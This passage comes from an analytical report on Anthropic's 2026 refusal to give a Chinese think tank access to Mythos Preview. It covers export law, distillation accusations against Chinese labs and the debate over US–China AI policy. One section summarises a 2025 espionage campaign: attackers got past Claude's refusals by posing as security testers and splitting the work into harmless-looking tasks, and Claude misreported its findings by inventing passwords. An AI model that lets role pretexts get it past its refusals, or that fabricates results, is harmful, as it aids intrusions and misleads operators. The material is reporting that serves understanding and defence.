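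Sending a copy of the model's parameters abroad would have been closer to an ordinary export. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required a licence to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was scrapping the rule and would not enforce it.

Some Chinese customers were still off limits or legally risky. American companies may not do business with people and organisations under full US sanctions. They need a licence to send controlled technology to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist, or to support Chinese military intelligence. Outsiders cannot check whether any of these rules applied to the think tank without knowing its name.

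A licensing rule for hacking tools, in force since 2022, also restricts exports to China of software specially designed to create or deliver certain kinds of intrusion software. It probably would not have covered Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to hack and would have offered access to it rather than a copy. It is harder to say whether the rule would cover an exploit that the model wrote for a Chinese customer, since the customer would receive that code.

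Anthropic's ownership rule also went further than the government's. In late September 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic's update, the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by firms already on it. That November it suspended the extension for a year as part of a trade truce with Beijing. So in April 2026, a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company on the Entity List was not automatically on the list itself, but it could not use Claude.

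Anthropic's commercial terms have one clause on its Supported Regions Policy and another on US export and sanctions law, so a customer can comply with those laws and still violate the policy.

In June, two months after the Singapore meeting, Washington issued an order that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reported that it required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models, and called it a reversal. The order covered all foreigners, including those from allied countries, so it does not prove that China had been free of restrictions before. The filing that Anthropic made in autumn 2026, before selling shares to the public, is better evidence. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic still described a general ban as a possibility, warning investors that future laws or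 executive orders could stop it from serving customers linked to China.

### Changes up to December 2026

Anthropic kept its regional rules through the rest of the year and enforced them more strictly. It began checking some users' identities in April, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes how the company stepped up detection in the summer after reports that Chinese companies were getting access to Claude through overseas entities and cloud services.

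Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced new terms of use from 12 November and a clarification of the Supported Regions Policy. Russian media reported this as a new ban on employees of Russian companies abroad. Meduza compared the policy with the version dated 12 May and found no difference.

The May wording is somewhat broader than the test Anthropic announced in September 2025. The earlier threshold mentioned only stakes held by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, while the later version also includes stakes held by individuals there. A Singapore firm would now clearly be ineligible if a businesswoman in Beijing personally owned 60 per cent of it. Under the 2025 announcement, Anthropic would have had to rely on the wording about control to exclude the firm.

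## What had Anthropic accused Chinese users of doing with Claude?

Some people in China used Claude despite Anthropic's rules. By the time of the Singapore meeting, the company had publicly accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude for hacking and three Chinese AI companies of copying the model's abilities. Anthropic made more accusations of both kinds later in 2026, and the US government made its own accusations of copying. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic or the US government, and outsiders cannot check most of it.

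### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected it in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. It confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

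The attackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs and work through long tasks by itself. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with such attacks, so they pretended to be employees of legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small technical jobs that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, trying stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps.

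Anthropic based that estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, and it measures effort rather than importance. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes, but the human's part included the decision to attack. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

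Some outside security researchers were sceptical. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he found it hard to believe that attackers got so much more cooperation from these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont saw nothing new in the attackers' methods. He and others complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that help other defenders look for the same intruders.

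Beaumont was at least partly right about the methods, since Anthropic wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. The company claimed that the automation was new. The missing indicators are a bigger problem, because without them nobody outside Anthropic could test the attribution to China, for which the report gives no evidence.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes another group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha. The group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. They had Claude search security products for flaws around the clock, and it found several previously unknown ones. Anthropic called this espionage but did not attribute it to the Chinese state. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable in any of its cases, so the group did this with weaker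 models.

### How distillation works

The AI companies that Anthropic accused wanted training material for distillation, in which a weaker "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. Google researchers introduced the method under that name in 2015. In their version, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible answer. If the teacher gives one next word a probability of 90 per cent and another 8 per cent, the student learns to do the same. These probabilities give the student more information than the right word alone.

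Customers who use Claude over the internet see only text, so labs now mostly use a simpler version of distillation. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and once sat on OpenAI's board, described it in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) as prompting one model to produce training data for another.

A lab might start with a large set of tasks, such as programs with bugs to fix. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. It adjusts the student's parameters until the student gives similar answers, then tests whether the student has improved on tasks it has not seen. The lab can also have the teacher mark the student's own attempts, and train the student to get better marks. The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer.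 Anthropic normally withholds Claude's raw reasoning, but several of the accused labs found ways to make Claude reveal it.

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude covertly, on a large scale and without permission. Distillation lets a lab speed up or skip parts of its own training. The lab never receives the teacher model's parameters, and Toner told the senators that distillation cannot be used to steal a model wholesale.

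### Why it matters more for a model like Mythos

A student model can gain dangerous abilities that nobody set out to copy. Anthropic reported in September that in its own research, distilled models gained abilities useful for hacking or biological weapons even when the saved answers contained little about those subjects. The student gains general reasoning ability, which helps with everything, but not the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic gave no figures for the size of the effect, but the effect is plausible because Mythos Preview's own hacking skill was also a by-product.

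A Chinese user could have passed on some of Mythos Preview's abilities using only its saved answers, without a copy of the model, and Anthropic could not have taken those answers back. They might also have included complete exploits, since the monitors in Project Glasswing did not block partners from writing them. If a lab had then trained a model on the answers and released its weights, anyone could have downloaded and run it, and Anthropic would have had no control over who did.

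According to Anthropic, at least one Chinese lab specifically sought hacking ability. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which was open to the public.

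### The charges against Chinese labs

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation of distillation on 23 February 2026, before it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic did not break down the accounts by lab, though it wrote that Moonshot had used hundreds.

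DeepSeek was the most famous of the three but accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. In some of them, it asked Claude for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer users away from those topics. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic noticed, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

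Anthropic made a similar charge against Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. It wrote that distillation could help China reach Mythos Preview's capabilities faster. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

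The Alibaba campaign began in the same month as the Singapore meeting, but nothing public connects them.

By September Anthropic had attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese labs, including SenseTime and MiniMax. It gave these figures for the other five:

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | over 3,500 at the peak |
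| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | no figure |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 |

The totals are not directly comparable, because the periods differ so much. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, over three times Moonshot's rate.

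Alibaba's total is also hard to reconcile with the June letter, which implies about 640,000 exchanges a day. To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba would have had to average more than two million a day after 5 June. That is possible, since Anthropic reported a peak of nearly three million, but Anthropic may instead have later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Anthropic did not explain the difference.

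According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests on to Claude, so people who thought they were using a Chinese model were getting Claude's answers. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Its 23 million exchanges therefore probably include many that mainly served customers, and Anthropic did not publish how many were used for training.

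The relayed requests included working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from a user Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military. If Anthropic is right, the Chinese labs were exposing their customers' secrets to an American company.

### What Washington alleged

The White House made its accusation on 23 April, the same month as the Singapore meeting. In a memo to government departments, Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. According to passages quoted by Asia Times, he wrote that these entities used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. Kratsios also conceded that models built this way do not match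 the original's full performance.

News reports often shortened this to an accusation that China was stealing from American labs "on an industrial scale". The memo's phrase about foreign entities is narrower, because a private company in Beijing can copy a model without the Chinese government asking it to.

Kratsios promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The article favours sanctions on the labs but acknowledges that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the companies whose models the labs had targeted, and that the public record did not show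 how much any one lab depended on distillation.

On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot by name. He wrote that the government had information that the company had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3, an open-weight model it had just released that competed with the best American ones. According to Kratsios, Moonshot did this using an internal platform that could switch between different routes to American models. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported that the White House had also accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and had threatened sanctions.

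Several researchers doubted the part about Fable. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, pointed out that Fable became publicly available on 1 July, only about two weeks before Kimi K3 came out. He thought that was too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that distillation was becoming less useful as Chinese labs relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. He said that if copying answers were enough, everyone could catch up that way.

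Hancock's point makes it very unlikely that Fable's answers explain most of what Kimi K3 can do, but Moonshot could still have used some of them. Fable had also been public for three days in June, and a lab can add a small amount of new data late in training.

Anthropic's September report only partly supports the White House. It describes extensive distillation of Claude by Moonshot, but the campaigns it lists targeted Anthropic's Opus models, and the vast majority of requests in the ten-day sample of Moonshot's traffic went to Opus. The evidence suggests that Moonshot probably trained on Claude's answers, but the specific claim about Fable and Kimi K3 depends on information the government has not published.

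On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had been distilling American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). This is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed the distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

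Toner had been more cautious in April, when she told the Senate that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they kept up. In October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the disclosures still did not measure how important distillation was to China's wider AI sector.

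### The Chinese denials

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered the White House memo on 24 April by calling the American claims "utterly groundless", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). He said that China firmly opposed US smears against its achievements in AI, and urged Washington to respect the facts, discard its bias, stop technological coercion and do more to help scientific exchange and cooperation between the two countries. He also said there was no evidence for the remarks, according to *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026).

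A spokesperson for the Chinese Embassy in Washington called the claims against Moonshot "entirely unfounded". Moonshot had not commented when SiliconANGLE published its report.

China's Ministry of Commerce gave a longer answer on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard and "hegemonic behavior". It argued that Washington was ignoring how quickly Chinese models followed American ones, and that some Chinese models were already among the best in the world. It credited these achievements to years of basic research.

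The ministry then said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models for research and training, and that some large American multinationals regarded distillation as a widely used technique. It also cited nearly 200 American startups that had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. The ministry said China would take "all measures necessary" to defend its interests, but also wanted more dialogue on AI, in line with what the two countries' leaders had agreed.

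CSET, which translated the statement, commented that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that the practice was widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, but the second weakens the first, because if everyone distills models, a Chinese company probably does too. The ministry's second argument is really that distillation is acceptable.

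Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes that case in more detail. It points out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley used output from OpenAI's models to build the well-known models Alpaca and Vicuna. It also cites developers' discovery that Composer 2, a coding model from the American company behind the Cursor programming tool, was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

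The Cursor example is a weak parallel to secretly collecting answers through fake accounts, because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's parameters for others to build on. Alpaca and Vicuna are better examples of common practice, but they were academic projects. Toner said people largely accept distillation by outside researchers who are not trying to build a commercial competitor.

### Can anyone tell distillation from heavy ordinary use?

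A single request usually doesn't reveal its purpose. Anthropic's example from February is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business might want. The number of requests per account doesn't reveal much either. The figures in the Alibaba letter come to about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, and a programmer using Claude to write software could easily send more.

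The signs appear when Anthropic looks at many accounts together. It found tens of thousands of near-identical requests, spread over hundreds of accounts and all aimed at one narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent their traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic linked accounts to labs using network addresses and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

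This is good evidence that people at the labs used Claude heavily while hiding who they were. It is weaker evidence of what they did with the answers, since training happens on the labs' own computers. Timing can help show this, as when Anthropic matched MiniMax's traffic to MiniMax's public product plans. But Anthropic has published only totals and a few examples, not the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its analysis. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and it used the February accusations to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

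Anthropic could miss distillation or mistake legitimate use for it. The proxy services that resell Claude in China mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and Anthropic found traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts that Alibaba was using. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate customers.

The distinction would have been even harder to draw with Mythos Preview. A bank checking its software thoroughly would send huge numbers of similar requests on one narrow subject, as Anthropic's testers did with OpenBSD. If an approved Chinese bank had done that and secretly passed the answers to an AI lab, its traffic might have looked normal.

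## Why did Anthropic say no?

By April 2026 Anthropic had many reasons to distrust a Chinese customer. But it does not seem to have explained publicly why it turned down the request in Singapore, and press accounts of the meeting report the refusal but not the reasons for it. Two days after the Times story, the company published *2028* (2026), a long policy paper on AI competition with China that discusses Mythos Preview by name but does not mention the request.

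The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*, a short summary of the Times article, adds that the company reportedly refused on the spot. If so, the staff in the room were probably applying a policy they already knew, without consulting their bosses or Washington. But this detail may be the summary's own interpretation, so it deserves little weight.

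Anyone who wants to know Anthropic's reasons has to infer them from its published positions and its situation in April 2026. It may have thought the model too dangerous to give to almost anybody, expected the US government to forbid the deal, or believed that China in particular should not have the model. Anthropic may well have had all three reasons.

### The danger of the model

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because hackers could exploit it, and that reason alone would have ruled out most applicants from any country. Project Glasswing was for organisations that build or maintain important software. Think tanks do neither, so by that standard Anthropic would also have refused the Carnegie Endowment, which hosted the meeting.

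But the representative reportedly wanted access for China, which has many banks and software makers that would have met the test. Anthropic did give some foreign organizations access, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The June expansion also included NATO, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). China was not among the countries that the Financial Times named.

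Anthropic also withholds its less dangerous models from Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*, the September 2025 ownership rule covered every Claude model, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model with no unusual hacking ability. Claude Fable 5, the public model, is not sold in China either.

Fudan University also cites a June Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. If that is right, Anthropic did not object to every offensive use of the model, and it cared a lot about who the attacker was. The model's danger explains why Anthropic chose its users one by one, but not why it ruled out all Chinese users.

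### What Washington would have allowed

Anthropic had strong reason to avoid another fight with the US government in April. On 27 February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company said could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

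Then the administration wanted Mythos, and Amodei met officials at the White House on 17 April. Both sides described the conversation warmly, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). An AFP report in The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), said they had only recently started to mend ties. Giving the model to China that month would very likely have ended the reconciliation. In its statement to Axios about the White House's resistance to wider access, Anthropic listed "America's lead in the AI race" among the priorities it shared with the government, which it could not easily have done if it had a Chinese customer.

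Later events make it even clearer that Washington would have objected. The June order barring foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that an administration official said any future model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. According to Zhou, Anthropic wrote in its autumn investor filing that the government was paying more and more attention to AI companies' contacts with Chinese state actors.

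None of this shows that Washington caused the refusal. No general law in April prohibited Anthropic from serving a Chinese customer, and no report describes an instruction to refuse. Officials at the National Security Council were alarmed when they heard about the exchange, which suggests they learned of it afterwards. The White House's objection to giving more users access surfaced only on 29 April, quite possibly after the Singapore meeting.

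Anthropic had also just shown, in its dispute with the Pentagon, that it would defy the government when it disagreed, despite serious consequences. It mostly agreed with the government on China, and its ownership rule was stricter than anything Washington required. The government would probably have stopped Anthropic from giving China access, but there is no sign that Anthropic wanted to.

### The objection to China's government

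Anthropic had described China as an adversarial nation long before the meeting, when it announced the ownership rule in 2025. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei called the sale of advanced chips to China "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*. In February, while Trump was accusing the company of endangering national security, Amodei told CBS News that "we have to defend our country from autocratic adversaries like China" (Fortune, 2026).

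The Next Web's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) calls Anthropic the American AI company most hawkish on China and quotes Amodei describing China's ruling party as "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments.

This objection fits the facts better than the other two reasons. It explains why Anthropic withholds even old models from Chinese companies, and why it could accept users in Germany and India but not in China. The dispute over who sent the representative also matters less, because Anthropic's position is that any organisation under Beijing's jurisdiction may have to hand over what it has. Anthropic would therefore have refused a private institute acting alone as well as a ministry.

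Despite these views, Anthropic supports private meetings with Chinese experts and sent people to one. It explained in the 2028 paper how it reconciles these talks with holding back the technology.

### The argument of the 2028 paper

The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out that Anthropic released the paper on 14 May, during Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating AI export rules. The paper is the fullest statement of the company's views on China. It is good evidence of what Anthropic believed that spring, but weaker evidence of what its staff were thinking in Singapore, because it came out after the refusal.

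Anthropic expects "transformative" AI, which it likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre, to have arrived by 2028. It thinks the political systems where people build the most capable AI will shape the rules for everyone else. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears AI will remove that limit. It also expects AI to change the military balance.

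Anthropic grants that Chinese labs have world-class researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but argues that they lack computing power. According to an analysis it cites, Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Anthropic believes Chinese labs stay close to the American ones only because they smuggle chips, rent computers in other countries, distil American models and use those models as tools in their own research. If the US and its allies closed these routes, Anthropic thinks, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

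Anthropic then describes two versions of 2028. In the one it prefers, Washington has closed the gaps and American models are one to two years ahead. A leap in ability as big as Mythos Preview's would reach China only in 2029 or 2030, and democracies would use that time to repair their software and set rules for AI. Most of the world would use American AI systems, and Washington would have more leverage over Beijing on AI and trade.

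In the other scenario, the US government has done nothing more, and Chinese models are a few months behind American ones. China does not need to overtake the US for the outcome to be bad. It puts slightly weaker models to use faster across its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap, good-enough systems to poorer countries. Its military hackers get into important networks in most of the world.

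To reach the first outcome, Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, measures against distillation and government support for exports of American AI. It does not discuss whether an American company should ever sell a model to a Chinese customer. But it lists China's continued access to the best American models for AI research among the causes of the bad outcome. By that reasoning, giving Mythos Preview to a Chinese laboratory would have helped bring about the outcome Anthropic was warning against.

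Anthropic also wrote in the paper that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model at Mythos Preview's level, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system that can find and combine vulnerabilities by itself, and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. This argument depends on who goes first, because the first user can attack before defenders know what to repair. It applies with somewhat less force to the Singapore request, since a Chinese user admitted in April would have come slightly after the American defenders. But it still applies, because almost all the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched.

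### Do safety talks go better when one side is far ahead?

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks the talks are most likely to be productive when the US has a large advantage. It reasons that a country far ahead has more influence over how others build AI. In a close race, companies rush to release models without proper tests, and governments are afraid to regulate the companies.

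As evidence, it cites a count from last year in which only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model, under a common jailbreak, complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

These numbers are good evidence that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, but they are no evidence that a bigger American lead would make the labs take more. Anthropic gives no example of a rival who became easier to negotiate with after falling behind, and the best-known precedent suggests the opposite. In 1946, when only the US had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, when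 they were roughly equal. That is only one case, and by 1972 satellites had also made such an agreement easier to check.

Geopolitechs described a suspicion that Washington offers mutual limits only when its lead is small. If Beijing shares that suspicion, it has a reason to catch up before it negotiates. Anthropic's approach could still work if China concluded that it could not catch up. The refusal in Singapore was consistent with that approach, since the company's staff came to talk but did not give China access to the model.

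### Jeffrey Ding's objections

The most detailed criticism of the paper came from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding compared Anthropic's certainty to religious dogma and disputed seven of its assumptions. Anthropic does not appear to have replied, although its paper had already addressed a few of his points.

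Ding began with the deadline. In January 2025 Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and now the company was writing about 2028, so Ding joked that the technology is always two years away. The joke is a bit unfair, because AI that "has arrived" by 2028 could have arrived in 2027. Measured progress also supports Anthropic's timeline. The length of task that the best models could complete half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours, according to figures that Fudan University took from a later Anthropic report.

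Ding's objection about what happens after a powerful model exists is more serious. Anthropic wrote that a regime could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten earlier technologies of similar breadth, and all of them spread slowly. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI needs ten years or more to affect national power, a two-year lead matters less, and the long-term drawbacks of export controls matter more, such as the risk of pushing China to build its own chip industry.

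Ding is probably right about armies as a whole, but the argument is weakest on hacking, the ability at issue in Singapore. Hackers don't need new factories or a new military doctrine to use a better model. The group Anthropic caught in September 2025 had started using Claude Code within months of its release.

Ding has better evidence than Anthropic on how quickly China adopts technology. In Anthropic's second scenario, China puts AI to use faster than the US. The company cites Beijing's "AI+" programme, which shows what Beijing intends. Ding cites China's record with cloud computing, which Chinese businesses have adopted at half the American rate despite having strong domestic suppliers.

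Ding also rejects the choice between two futures. Ding thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. The two countries' systems are not neatly separate either. For example, the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic called its scenarios hypothetical, but it used them to tell policymakers that they had to act that year, so it matters whether a third outcome is more likely than either.

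Two of Ding's objections concern distillation and safety. Ding doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain about distillation, given its own book-piracy settlement, but this has no bearing on whether the complaint is true. On safety, Ding cites a mathematical model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues, in which extra competitors sometimes make the outcome safer. That result concerns the number of competitors and has little bearing on the size of the leader's advantage. Ding's stronger, practical point is that tighter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate, perhaps including on devices built into chips that could one day verify an agreement. Ding accepts that the controls may be worth this loss of cooperation, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge the loss.

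The objection closest to the Singapore request concerns Anthropic's remark about a Chinese Mythos, though Ding concedes that the remark has "some validity". Chinese rules on software vulnerabilities may require a lab to tell the government about a model like this, or at least about the flaws it finds. But according to a study Ding cites, the rules are unclear about who has to report and how serious a flaw must be, and the ministry in charge probably couldn't handle the volume of reports. Ding is also unconvinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

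This weakens the claim that the Party would automatically have had first access, but it does little to weaken the case for refusing. A fair chance that Beijing would get hold of a Chinese customer's results would have been reason enough, since a single leaked exploit could do a lot of damage.

Anthropic addressed two common objections to export controls, so the charge of dogma is overstated. Some critics fear that the controls speed up China's own chip industry. Anthropic replied that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls and still have not caught up. Others argue that scarcity forces Chinese labs to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic answered that finding such methods itself takes a lot of computing power. Both replies are reasonable, but a lead that lasts until 2028 does not show that the controls will still work in 2035, the period Ding worries about.

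### Commercial motives

Chinese critics mostly attacked Anthropic's motives. Liang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, objected that a technology company had overstepped its role by appointing itself adviser to the US government on containing China. They noted that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at salaries of up to $295,000. In their view, the company wanted to make Chinese labs look dependent on American work, get Washington to hold back its competitors, and obtain official help with sales abroad. They attributed this to price, since by their figures Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much to run as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's.

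The complaint that Anthropic is overstepping its role is weak, because companies everywhere lobby their governments about foreign competitors, and Anthropic knows more than most about what its models can do. But every measure it recommended would help its business, so its estimates of the Chinese threat deserve the caution that people normally apply to lobbying. Even if Anthropic published no papers, deciding which countries may use a tool for finding flaws in banks and power stations would be close to making foreign policy.

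The Fudan scholars see Anthropic's safety work as branding. They say the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, like the limits on military use and the regular reports on misuse, presents Anthropic as the responsible company and strengthens its market position. They point out that the two military limits, which bar mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect people in the US. In June Anthropic called for a coordinated pause in AI development three days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of $965 billion. A second essay from Fudan University describes a policy essay by Amodei as partly a message to investors. American rivals have made similar charges, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

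Anthropic also put billions of dollars at risk in its dispute with the Pentagon, and a firm interested only in its image would probably have settled first. The company told investors that its position on AI safety could bring heightened scrutiny and political backlash, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. That warning is weak evidence of its motives, because companies list every risk they can think of in such filings.

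Anthropic estimates that its ownership rule cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That loss is substantial, but it does not refute the critics. If a reputation for safety and patriotism added even 1 per cent to a valuation of $965 billion, it would be worth nearly $10 billion. The estimate also concerns ordinary Claude sales. Refusing Mythos Preview to a few Chinese users in April cost Anthropic almost nothing, since it was giving its partners free credits anyway.

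The rule's scope is better evidence of Anthropic's motives than its cost is. Anthropic turned away Chinese-owned banks and video game makers as well as Chinese AI labs, even though the banks and game makers would have paid and posed no competitive threat. If it had only wanted to hold back competitors, it could have barred just the labs. The blanket ban fits Anthropic's stated worry about Beijing's power over Chinese companies, though it is also simpler to enforce than a narrower one.

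In August a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV demanded that the United States and China separate real security threats from technological competition, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Anthropic could not easily accept that distinction, because in the 2028 paper it treats the American lead as a form of security in itself. On that view, a Chinese company that only competes well is already part of the threat.

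## Would access have made China safer, or only better armed?

Chinese security specialists saw the American lead as a danger to their own networks. That spring, one analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a "fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic quoted the line in its 2028 paper to show how big a jump Mythos Preview was. But much of the analyst's essay is about defence, and it contains the beginnings of a good argument for letting China use the model.

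### The case for access

Chinese banks, power grids and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, including the Linux kernel. Under a policy known as Xinchuang, China has spent years replacing foreign software with domestic products, but the analyst pointed out that those products still contain a lot of open-source code. An American agency could use Mythos to search that code and keep the flaws it found secret. The analyst feared that China's power, finance and transport systems might then collapse at the first attack in a crisis.

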